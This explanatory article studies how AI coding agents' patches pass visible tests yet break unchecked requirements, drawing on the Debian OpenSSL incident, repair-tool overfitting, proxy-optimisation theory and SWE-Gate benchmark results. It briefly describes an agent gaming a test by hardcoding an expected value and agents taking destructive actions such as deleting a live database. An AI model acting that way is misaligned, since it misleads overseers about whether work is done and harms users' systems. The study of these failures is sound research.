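# AI agent fixes that clear one error and break a requirement nobody checked

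## How a fix in one domain can cause a failure in another

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a code repository, runs commands and tests, and decides when the task is done. Programmers often give one a fault to repair, such as a crash, a wrong result or a repeated log warning. The agent produces a patch, the set of code changes that make up the fix. In many projects the patch then goes to the maintainers as a pull request, a proposed change that they accept or reject.

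A patch can remove the reported fault and still do damage elsewhere. It may speed up a web page by dropping the labels that a blind user's screen reader depends on, or fix a crash by copying in code whose licence the project cannot accept. A cross-domain failure occurs when a successful fix in one domain violates a requirement in another. Human programmers cause these failures too.

### The loop an agent runs

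Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides its coding agent's work into three phases: gather context, take action, and verify results. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes how OpenAI's coding agent might handle a typical request, such as fixing a bug in a login module. The agent might read several files, run the existing tests to find which ones fail, edit the code, and run the tests again. If a linter (a program that flags style errors and common mistakes) then reports an error, the agent corrects it and reruns the tests before producing its final version.

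Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives two stopping conditions for such a session: Claude judges that it has completed the task, or it needs more context. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, each round ends either with a request to run another tool, whose output goes back to the model, or with a final answer. The decision to stop therefore depends heavily on what the tools have returned so far. A failing test gives the agent a reason to continue, but a broken licence condition produces no output unless a tool checks for it. The agent can still open the licence file or the project's security policy, but no failing test will prompt it to do so.

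### Two groups of tests

The usual way to grade an agent's patch goes back to *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. *SWE-bench* started with about 90,000 pull requests and selected merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Further filtering left 2,294 tasks. Each task gives the agent the issue text and the code as it stood before the human fix.

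Functional tests, which automatically check that the program does what the task asked for, then determine the grade. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the human fix and pass after it, so they show whether the fault is gone. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after, so they guard against regressions, in which something that worked or complied before a change no longer does. The agent sees neither group, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, and a patch succeeds only if every test passes. A survey from November, *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), still describes success in much the same way.

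In everyday work, the agent can run the project's own tests, but there is often no test for the new fault until the agent or the user writes one. Until then, the only sign of success may be that an error message has stopped appearing.

Both groups of tests cover only requirements that a programmer thought to test. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests come from one pull request and confirm one fix. The PASS_TO_PASS tests come from earlier work on the project, but *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified.

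Many such requirements are constraints, which rule out some working patches on grounds such as security, licence, speed or compatibility. A constraint is implicit if it applies to the task but the request does not state it. It is unchecked if no test or tool available to the agent would detect a violation. A patch that passes the functional tests but breaks a constraint is a hidden failure, and a patch that passes both the functional tests and the constraint tests is a joint success.

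An ordinary pass rate does not distinguish between these last two outcomes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For any constraint that the tests leave out, the share of tasks on which a model with the higher score both passes the tests and meets the constraint could be anywhere from zero to 80.3%. Experiments such as SWE-Gate, which takes its requirements from code review, try to measure directly how often each outcome occurs.

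Judging by OpenAI's efforts to repair them, better functional tests would not close this gap. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened. It chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the sample overrepresents flawed ones. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they required functions that the task description never mentioned. Both flaws cause tests to reject good patches. The later audit of SWE-Bench Pro also counted the opposite error, tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. This was the label human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, and an automated review applied it to 4.1%.

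Both audits checked whether the tests match the requested behaviour. OpenAI's stated ideal is test cases that "fully verify correct functionality", which doesn't cover a licence condition or a spending limit. The clean-up may even remove tests of implicit constraints, because a hidden test for something the request omits counts as a defect unless a competent reader could infer the requirement. That rule is fair to the models, but a well-kept benchmark of this type will tend to contain few of the unstated requirements that real projects have.

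### The Debian OpenSSL change of 2006

Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, distributes its own modified copy of OpenSSL, a library of cryptographic code that servers use to create keys and encrypt traffic. On 19 April 2006, a user filed a complaint, recorded in Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), about warnings from the memory checker Valgrind. Valgrind warns when a program uses memory that nothing has written to yet, and OpenSSL's random number generator triggered so many of these warnings that programmers had trouble finding real errors in their own software.

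The generator keeps a pool of unpredictable data, or entropy. In *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, Cox (2008) traces the fault to two functions, RAND_add, which mixes new data into the pool, and RAND_bytes, which draws random bytes from it. Both contained the line `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)`, which mixes the contents of a buffer (a stretch of memory) into the pool.

In RAND_bytes, the buffer is where the output will be written. Its existing contents add little randomness, and OpenSSL already had a switch that turned this line off for users of another memory checker. In RAND_add, the buffer holds random data from the operating system, and the line adds that data to the pool. Some callers passed RAND_add a buffer they had only partly filled, so Valgrind flagged both places.

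On 1 May 2006, the package's Debian maintainer asked the OpenSSL developers' mailing list about removing the two lines and wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has". Someone replied from an openssl.org address the same day: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another person agreed the next morning. Debian's record marks the complaint as fixed on 14 May. The security advisory, Weimer's *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008), lists a slightly later release as the first vulnerable one and dates its upload to 17 September 2006.

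The warnings stopped, but RAND_add no longer put data into the pool, even though it still raised its estimate of how much entropy the pool held. This also defeated a safeguard, because RAND_bytes returns an error only when that estimate is too low. The only input that still varied much was the process ID, a number from 1 to 32,767 that the operating system assigns to each running program. According to the Debian Wiki, that left 32,767 possible streams of random numbers on each type of processor architecture, and 98,301 across the three types affected. A given program could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of one type and size on one architecture. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) estimated in *When Private Keys are Public* that an attacker could generate every possible key pair in hours to days, then look up the private key for any weak public key.

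Debian disclosed the flaw on 13 May 2008 as CVE-2008-0166, almost 20 months after the September upload. Cox, replying to a reader, could not think of a plausible test that would have found it. Any single run produced a perfectly good random stream, but two machines could easily produce the same one. If process IDs were spread evenly, the standard birthday calculation gives an even chance of a duplicate among about 213 keys of one kind gathered from different machines. But a programmer would write that test only after stating the requirement that no two machines may share a key. A chat log beneath Cox's essay suggests that Luciano Bello, who discovered the flaw, found it by accident when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting repeats.

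Weak keys already in use stayed weak after the code was corrected. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak certificates. The scans began four days after disclosure, and 30% of the servers that were vulnerable then were still vulnerable almost six months later. Machines that had never run Debian were also exposed, because users had copied their weak keys to them. Edge (2008) reports in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that Debian suspended key-based logins on its own machines and reset every password. In May 2022, a draft rule of the CA/Browser Forum (2022), where browser makers and web certificate issuers agree on standards, still required issuers to reject these keys.

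Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team blamed local patching by distributors and advised in *The perils of security tools*, "never fix a bug you don't understand." Cox instead blamed the process, since the maintainer knew he was no expert, asked the experts and got bad advice. One reader pointed out that the experts may have approved the change only as a debugging aid, not for everybody's copy, and Cox conceded that the exchange allows that reading. Hudson (2008), in *The actual change*, admitted to missing the problem on a first look at the patch, because it shows the two identical lines without the surrounding code. Cox's account seems more useful here, because Laurie's advice assumes that people can tell when they understand a bug. According to Cox, the user who filed the original complaint had also proposed a correct fix.

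A coding agent with the same task would see what the maintainer saw, a stream of warnings and then silence.

### Failures that resemble it

Three other problems are easy to confuse with a cross-domain failure, and they call for different remedies.

An incomplete fix leaves part of the reported fault in place. Django, a framework for building websites, once accepted user names that ended in a line break. Two validators had the same faulty pattern, one for plain English characters and one for international text. The human-written fix that OpenAI reproduces in its February audit corrects both. A patch that changed only the first would be incomplete.

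A patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, caused a regression in the same function it fixed. When the user had switched automatic evaluation off, SymPy refused to create an ordinary point and wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* shows the patch from an agent called CodeStory, which makes the function check for imaginary coordinates only when evaluation is on. This removes the false error, but with evaluation off the function would now also accept coordinates that really are imaginary. One more functional test on the same function could expose this.

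An agent games a test when it deliberately makes the test pass without fixing the fault. Suppose a test expects a tax calculation to give 42.50 for one sample invoice. If the agent adds a line that returns 42.50 for that invoice, the test passes, but every other invoice still comes out wrong.

In a cross-domain failure, an agent fixes one problem completely and without cheating, but the fix breaks a requirement in another domain. For example, an agent might fix a failing file upload by making the storage folder readable to everyone. Uploads then work in every case, but the change violates the company's access policy. More upload tests will not reveal the violation, so someone has to check who can read the folder.

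The boundaries between domains are not perfectly sharp. The Debian change could be called a regression in the same function, since RAND_add exists to add entropy and stopped doing so. It belongs with the cross-domain failures because domains are defined by requirement rather than by location in the code. The generator appeared to work as before to any program calling the library, but it had lost a security property.

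### Domains and their checkers

A checker is a program that determines whether one constraint is satisfied, violated or not applicable. Every domain in the table has checkers, but they cover only some of the requirements that matter.

| Domain | A typical constraint | What a checker can decide | What still needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Users can read only their own records | Whether the code contains a password, a package with a known flaw or certain dangerous patterns | Whether the access policy still holds |
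| Licences and project rules | No code under a licence that conflicts with the project's own | Whether files carry a recognised licence text and follow the formatting rules | Where unlabelled code came from; conventions that nobody wrote down |
| Performance | A search finishes within a set time | Time and memory on a chosen workload | Which workloads and limits matter |
| Accessibility | Every control works with a keyboard and a screen reader | Missing labels, poor colour contrast | Whether a label makes sense to the person who hears it |
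| Cost and operations | A change neither multiplies the cloud bill nor destroys live data | Estimated cost; settings that a written policy forbids | Whether a command is safe on this system at this moment |

The last row differs from the others because a command on a live system takes effect at once, as incidents with AI agents have shown. A reviewer can still catch a poor licence choice later.

A checker also helps only if it runs. ByteByteGo lists test suites, linters and type checkers (programs that check that each operation receives the kind of data it expects) as the tools for Codex. A licence scanner or an accessibility checker runs only if someone installs it and either tells the agent to use it or sets it to run on every change. Until then, the agent gets no check results for those requirements, even if a good checker exists.

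## Theory: why passing a visible check leaves other requirements exposed

Most faults have many possible repairs. Call the set of patches that pass the visible tests P, and the set that also satisfy every constraint G. G lies inside P and is usually smaller. When an agent stops because the tests pass, its patch is in P, but the tests can't show whether it is also in G. If the agent chooses within P without regard to the constraints, the chance that its patch is in G depends only on how much of P belongs to G and how likely the agent is to write each patch.

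### Counting the ways to fail

Suppose a task has ten unchecked constraints, and a patch that passes the tests has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one. The chance that it keeps all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of passing patches break at least one. If a project accepts five such patches, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them breaks a constraint. Adding a perfect check for one of the ten constraints lowers the chance that a single passing patch breaks a constraint only from 40% to 37%.

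The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A 5% violation rate on each of ten constraints means an average of half a violation per patch, but the share of bad patches could be anywhere from 5%, if the same patches break all ten constraints, to 50%, if no patch breaks more than one. Assuming independence gives a result near the top of that range.

Real violations probably cluster, because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose nine tasks in ten touch nothing sensitive, and the tenth has a 50% chance of breaking each constraint. The average rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of patches contain a violation, and those patches typically break several constraints. A team could then catch nearly all violations by reviewing the sensitive tasks closely, whereas if violations were spread thinly over all tasks, it would need to check every constraint on every patch.

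### Plausible patches and correct patches

Researchers met this problem years before language models could write patches. Early repair tools such as GenProg generated many small edits and kept any that passed the project's tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch plausible if it produces the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct only if it repairs the defect. They re-examined the published patches of three tools, all for defects in the same collection of 105 from C programs. They also built a fourth tool, Kali, which can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a statement or making a function return early.

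| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Faulty test scripts explain the drop from "reported" to "plausible". For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. Also, 36 of the collection's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of behaviour with nothing to repair.

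The drop from "plausible" to "correct" is more relevant here. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an inserted return or exit. Often the failing test was the only one that used a feature, so removing the feature removed the failure. One libtiff defect was a badly coded guard against integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the memory reserved for it. The test suite had a case where the guard wrongly fired but none where it needed to fire. The tools deleted the guard, which reopened CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run their own code.

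Deletions like this suggest that a test suite can make violations of a constraint more common among accepted patches, as well as fail to detect them. Suppose 20% of the patches an agent tries would break some constraint. Removing a check is easier than correcting it, so suppose also that these patches pass the tests 60% of the time, while compliant ones pass only 30% of the time. One third of the passing patches would then break the constraint, compared with 20% of all patches tried.

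*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) evaluated automatically generated patches with tests that the repair tools never saw. Students wrote the 998 buggy programs for six small assignments. Each assignment had one test suite written by the instructor and another that the researchers generated, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a model solution. The repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair), received the instructor's tests. The median patch that passed all the tests its tool received passed 75% of the researchers' tests. The patches had overfitted, meaning they suited the tests the tool saw better than the specification behind them.

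Fuller test suites led to better patches. But when a program already passed most of its tests, as a mature project usually does, both tools were more likely to lower its score on held-out tests than to raise it. The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in tools that construct patches by logical analysis of the program instead of trial and error, so trial-and-error search isn't the only cause.

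Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed its bad patches. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect, and none after the researchers added two more tests. The added tests shrank P until GenProg could no longer find a patch in it, but they would still have passed a patch whose only defect was the licence of the code it copied.

### When requirements share a budget

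In the patch-set model, violations happen by chance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which harm becomes certain. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing together. The person gives an AI system a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises that score as far as it can.

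They first prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score again.

That may or may not cause serious harm, and the main theorem gives the exact condition under which it does. For every level of utility u (how good the outcome is for the person), the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this harm is no longer guaranteed.

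The proof holds however the system optimises, but it assumes that utility and resource use both vary continuously and increase with every attribute, and that the proxy increases with every attribute it includes. It also assumes that the system pushes the proxy to its limit and that nobody revises the proxy along the way.

For example, suppose a web service has a speed score a and a security score b. Either score can be negative, but their sum can be at most 6. Utility is −(2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ), so the harm from low speed or low security doubles with each point lost. The service starts out slow and very secure, and the proxy is speed alone.

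| Speed | Security | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | −1.02 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | −1.02 |
| 8 | −2 | −4.00 |
| 10 | −4 | −16.00 |

The first three points of speed clearly improve the service, but by the sixth it is no better than at the start. After that, every two additional points roughly quadruple the harm. The final harm depends on how far security can fall. If it cannot fall below 0, the process stops in the third row with no net loss, but if it can fall to −4, the process continues to the last row.

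Some software requirements do compete like this, such as speed and checking a user's permissions on every request. But the Debian maintainer faced no such trade-off, since a correct fix would have silenced the warnings and kept the random data. Neither did the agent in the earlier upload folder example, which could have given access to the upload program alone. In both cases, P contained good patches that had no added drawback, so the simpler explanation, that the visible results did not separate them from the bad ones, is enough. Stating the constraint may be sufficient in such cases, but when there is a trade-off, someone also has to decide how much speed to give up.

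### Paying only for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) reached a related result about employment contracts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider a homeowner who hires a contractor. The contractor divides attention between things the owner can measure, such as finishing on time, and things the owner can't, such as care over details. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The burden on the contractor depends on the total attention given, not on how it is divided.

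If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract of this form sets α to zero. Any positive bonus makes attention to the measured part pay better, so the contractor moves all their attention there, and the job is finished on time but is worthless to the owner. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either part and is willing to divide the work as the owner asks. A zero bonus is still best even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

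The argument relies on people doing some work without a bonus for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that a worker may enjoy the job up to a point. In their other main example, teachers encourage some creative thinking without extra pay. A bonus for test scores draws effort away from creative thinking if the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's time. If teaching basic skills makes creative thinking easier to teach, the same bonus does less harm and may even help.

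If developers train a coding agent with rewards for passing tests, those rewards play a similar role to α. Developers could hardly set them to zero, because the agent also has to learn to write working code. Two other remedies in the economic model seem easier to apply to agents. When it is hard to reward workers for the right things, an employer can restrict what they do, much as a company can limit which files and commands an agent may use. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In software, one agent might fix faults while a separate reviewer checks only constraints. This division is imperfect because security is a property of the patch itself. The reviewer can reject an insecure patch, but the first agent then has to find another fix.

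### Penalties for changing things

Machine-learning researchers have studied unwanted damage as "side effects". In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many things to list. They argue that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. They also expect accidental changes to be harmful on average, because people may already have arranged the room to suit themselves.

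One response is to penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty β·d from the task reward, where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets the weight. The baseline is difficult to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people from changing things. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent can earn a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, as long as the comparison includes delayed effects.

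They propose relative reachability for d. This measure compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from the baseline with how easily it can reach that state now, then averages the losses. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead measures how much the agent's ability to pursue goals falls or rises. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action a in state s by the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| over a set of auxiliary goals, where Qᵢ is the total future reward the agent could obtain if it pursued goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing.

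The auxiliary goals can be random. In small grid-shaped test worlds, five were enough to prevent most of the side effects, probably because many goals depend on the same options remaining available. The penalty's weight still needs tuning. When Turner and colleagues set it above 1, the agent never reached the goal of any task.

These methods suit bug fixes poorly because the user has asked for a change. Krakovna and colleagues recognise the general difficulty, contrasting a vase that the agent can avoid with eggs that it must break to make an omelette. A suitable β can let the agent break the eggs while protecting the vase, because the reward for the omelette is large and the detour around the vase is short. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) also notes that some tasks can't be done without a side effect. In a patch, however, the same edit can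 make both the useful change and the harmful one.

It is also unclear what a penalty should measure. A penalty on the size of the edit would have favoured the two-line Debian patch and most of GenProg's deletions. A penalty on lost options would be close to zero for nearly every patch, because version control lets the agent restore any earlier state of the code. But restoring Debian's code did not fix the weak keys already in use. The penalty would also be small for making a folder readable to everyone, which changes what strangers can do but hardly affects the agent's own options. Comparing the program's behaviour before and after the patch would detect more damage, but it would also flag the intended repair.

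The penalties make more sense for an agent that runs commands on a live system. An agent asked to speed up a query might delete the only copy of a database, which the task didn't require and which makes many future states unreachable.

### Reading requirements from what already exists

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the same observation about the arranged room to infer what people want. In its example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been walking around the room, and most careless routes would have broken the vase. It is still intact, so she probably avoided it on purpose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a pristine carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

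The Reward Learning by Simulating the Past algorithm adds up the probabilities of the routes Alice could have taken to the present state s₀, given a candidate set of preferences θ. It then chooses the θ that makes s₀ most likely, by maximising ln p(s₀ | θ).

This method can recognise a change that people want, unlike a penalty on change. In one test, a toy train stops unless someone replaces its battery, and the robot's instructions mention only the door. Relative reachability and a simple penalty on deviation both counted battery use as damage, so the train stopped. The new algorithm inferred from the running train and one missing battery that Alice uses batteries to keep the train going, and it had the robot deliver another.

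The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase was then no evidence of her wishes, so the robot walked through it, while robots using either change penalty avoided it. The method also needed hand-picked features and full knowledge of how the environment works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed these requirements by using learned models to simulate human actions backwards in time. It reproduced specific skills in simulated physical environments from a single observed state.

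A code repository is also a state that people have shaped, so if every other upload route checks the user's permissions, a new route probably should too. But if a project has never copied outside code, an agent may learn nothing from its files about which licences its maintainers would refuse, as with the distant vase. Repair complicates the inference further because the existing state contains at least one mistake. The presence of the two OpenSSL lines suggested that someone wanted them, but the Valgrind warnings suggested an error. The trials described later address whether coding agents can reliably infer a project's norms.

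### How much of this applies to one patch

A coding agent usually stops once the tests pass, so it doesn't optimise without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps can be safe even with an incomplete proxy, if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Speed was such an attribute at the start of the example, so the first few points helped.

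The proof assumes efficient steps, meaning that the system reduces an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires. Without this assumption, a tiny gain can come with an enormous loss, and the only policy with a guarantee is to switch the system off immediately. Many cross-domain failures look inefficient in this sense. For example, opening a folder to everyone gives up far more security than a working upload requires. A patch's small size is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that it did little harm.

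Selection for the visible result can also build up over many patches. Agents retry until the tests pass, users run several attempts and keep one that works, and developers may train the next model on rewards for passing. A long series of patches that each make a service slightly faster and slightly less secure would move it down the table one step at a time.

Learned norms are a better reason to doubt the more pessimistic conclusions. A language model has trained on a great deal of human code, including code by people who respected constraints that no test covered, so it doesn't choose blindly within P. Prophet, a repair tool that learned the features of successful human patches and used them to rank its own candidates, gives an early hint that this kind of learning helps. Qi and colleagues report that it correctly repaired 14 of the defects in the collection where GenProg correctly repaired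 2. The contractor who takes care over unmeasured details is perhaps a closer model of such an agent than a system that optimizes only its score.

Still, learned norms should help more with some requirements than with others. Nearly every project forbids passwords in its source code, so a model will have seen that rule followed many times. A rule that one company adopted last month cannot be in the training data. Human code also contains many violations, as we would expect from the students' overfitting.

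The theory supports some testable predictions. Agents should break local rules more often than universal ones. Adding functional tests should do little to prevent violations of constraints in other domains. A new checker should reduce violations of its own constraint, but where requirements compete, some violations may shift to constraints that remain unchecked.

These arguments don't show how often fixes break unchecked requirements. The 5% in the opening calculation was an assumption, and a model with strong enough norms could have a violation rate close to zero without any constraint tests. The theory also doesn't show how strongly violations cluster or whether more capable models commit fewer of them. Measuring these things requires a second set of checks that the agent never sees, like the one Smith and colleagues used, but extended to requirements other than correct output.

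## Controlled experiments on requirements taken from code review

Maintainers reviewing pull requests often ask for changes to code that already works. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. A contributor wanted to leave some extra fields out of the library's output under a certain condition, and first did this by changing a public data format. A reviewer objected that the change would break code written for the old format and suggested a new parameter instead, which the contributor adopted. Both versions would have passed a functional test that checked only the output.

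He and colleagues turned comments like this into a benchmark of 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for the reported fault and another for the reviewer's constraint, and the agent sees neither set.

### From a review comment to a repair task

The researchers started with merged pull requests from mature Python projects and used a language model to extract the suggestions that reviewers had explicitly made. They then used simple rules to discard requests about formatting, naming, documentation or workflow, and any that were too vague to verify. For each remaining suggestion, they asked a model to describe a plausible repair that would fix the bug but ignore the reviewer's request. They dropped the suggestion if no such repair seemed possible.

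An AI agent then searched other projects for a place where the same kind of bug and the same constraint would both make sense, and planted the bug there. Planting it in different code makes it harder for a model to succeed by recalling the original fix from its training data.

One task concerns a function that saves a table of data as a file for the statistics package Stata. The planted bug makes the function silently accept data types that it doesn't support. According to the issue, the function should raise an explicit error, and the constraint is that the error message must contain the name of the unsupported type. The functional test tries to save a column of complex numbers and checks that an error occurs. The constraint test also checks that the message contains "complex128". A repair that raises an error with a generic message fixes the reported fault but leaves the user to work out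 which column caused it.

Every task had to produce the following results before the researchers accepted it.

| State of the code | Functional test | Constraint test | What this establishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | Passes | – | The functional test accepts correct behaviour |
| With the planted bug | Fails | – | The functional test detects the bug |
| Bug plus a non-compliant repair | Passes | Fails | A working repair can break the constraint |
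| Bug plus the "gold" repair | Passes | Passes | One repair can satisfy both |

The third row separates the constraint from the bug, since an agent can fix the bug and miss the constraint. The fourth shows that the task is possible. A language model then checked for subtler problems, such as a constraint test that enforces something that isn't in the description, and people inspected every task that remained.

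### Hidden failures when the agent knows the constraint

In the main condition, the agent received the issue and a plain-English statement of the constraint, but no check for it. Four models each attempted all 303 tasks once, using the same simple agent program.

GPT-5.5 produced 227 patches that passed the functional tests, and 160 of those also passed the constraint tests. He and colleagues derive four rates from such counts:

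- Functional success is the share of all tasks with a working patch: 227/303, or 74.9%.
- Constraint following is the share of working patches that also satisfy the constraint: 160/227, or 70.5%.
- Joint success is the share of all tasks where the patch does both: 160/303, or 52.8%. It equals the product of the first two rates.
- Hidden failure is the share of working patches that break the constraint: 67/227, or 29.5%.

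Across the four models, 221 of 644 working patches broke a constraint stated in the agent's instructions. The table compares this result with a second condition, in which the agent received only the issue. The counts for the second condition are derived from the published percentages.

| Model | Working patches, constraint stated | Hidden failures | Working patches, constraint withheld | Hidden failures |
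| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) | 229 | 104 (45.4%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) | 217 | 107 (49.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) | 212 | 97 (45.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 48 | 38 (79.2%) |
| All four | 644 | 221 (34.3%) | 706 | 346 (49.0%) |

### What stating the constraint changed

GPT-5.5's constraint following fell from 70.5% to 54.6% when the constraint was not stated. Its functional success hardly changed, at 75.6% without the statement and 74.9% with it. The other models lost between 3.3 and 9.9 points of functional success when they had to meet an extra requirement. He and colleagues suggest that the constraint may lead an agent away from a simpler patch that would have worked.

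That loss makes constraint following a slightly misleading measure, because it counts only working patches. GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose by 13.5 points when the agent knew the constraint, but 30 fewer patches worked, and the number that both worked and followed the constraint rose only from 110 to 120. If those 30 had all violated the constraint, losing them would alone explain about 8 of the 13.5 points. Joint success, which avoids this problem, rose by 11.5 points for GPT-5.5, 4.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3.3 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.0 for GPT-4o-mini.

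When the instructions left out the constraint, GPT-5.5 followed it about as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did (54.6% and 54.2%). GPT-5.5 did better only when the instructions included the constraint. This compares only two models, but it suggests that a stronger model may be better at using a stated requirement without being much better at guessing an unstated one.

The second condition also shows how much apparent compliance is coincidental. GPT-5.5 satisfied 125 constraints that nobody had mentioned, presumably because its usual way of writing code already met them. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Harness-IF*, using rules for coding agents such as those in a project's instruction files. They identified the rules that conflict with agents' default behavior, partly by rerunning tasks with the rule withheld. All 12 models they tested followed these rules less often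 than rules in general, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A project whose rules describe only what agents already do will therefore see good compliance but gain little from having the rules.

### Harder and easier constraints

In SWE-Gate, agents most often broke constraints that required them to look beyond the line that failed. One category requires fixes to cover all related cases as well as the reported one. Among working patches, GPT-5.5 satisfied 63.0% of these constraints, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 53.5% and GPT-5.4-mini 46.3%. The rates were similar for constraints on releasing resources such as open files (62.5%, 57.1% and 53.8%). The two weaker models also had difficulty encoding and escaping text correctly.

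Agents did better on constraints about local details. All three satisfied at least 74% of constraints on distinguishing a missing value from an empty one, or on preserving the order of items and arguments. The categories overlap and some are small, so their exact ranking means little.

Some of these cases don't fit the definition of a cross-domain failure well. A patch that repairs the reported case but not similar ones looks more like an incomplete fix, and an error message without a type name does little harm. SWE-Gate has categories for backward compatibility and performance, where failures can do more damage, but none for security or software licences.

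### How far the SWE-Gate rates generalise

The 49% hidden-failure rate applies only to tasks in which a natural repair could violate the constraint, because He and colleagues discarded tasks in which every plausible repair would comply. Estimating how often working patches break an unstated requirement in ordinary work would also require knowing how many ordinary tasks carry this risk.

Other features of the design could bias the figures in either direction. An AI agent planted the bugs, and planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones or may make the constraint seem less relevant. All the projects use Python. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, already has successors. People inspected the constraint tests, but some tests may still reject good patches. OpenAI found this problem when it audited benchmarks that people had also screened.

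Each model attempted each task once per condition. For the three stronger models, treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a standard error of about four points for the change in joint success. GPT-5.5's gain of 11.5 points is much larger than that, but the smaller gains could be noise.

The constraints also had to be testable, which leaves out some of what reviewers object to. The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tried to convert 595 already filtered review comments into executable tests and succeeded with 481. The remaining fifth, and much of what the filters removed, may include some of the most important objections, such as that a design will be hard to maintain. Agents could do better or worse on those than on the testable ones.

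### Real bugs, with language models as judges

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, used real bugs but no executable constraint tests. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, links 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to 1,787 constraints from code review discussions in the same six projects. Three language models compare each patch with each constraint and vote on whether the patch satisfies it, violates it or falls outside its scope.

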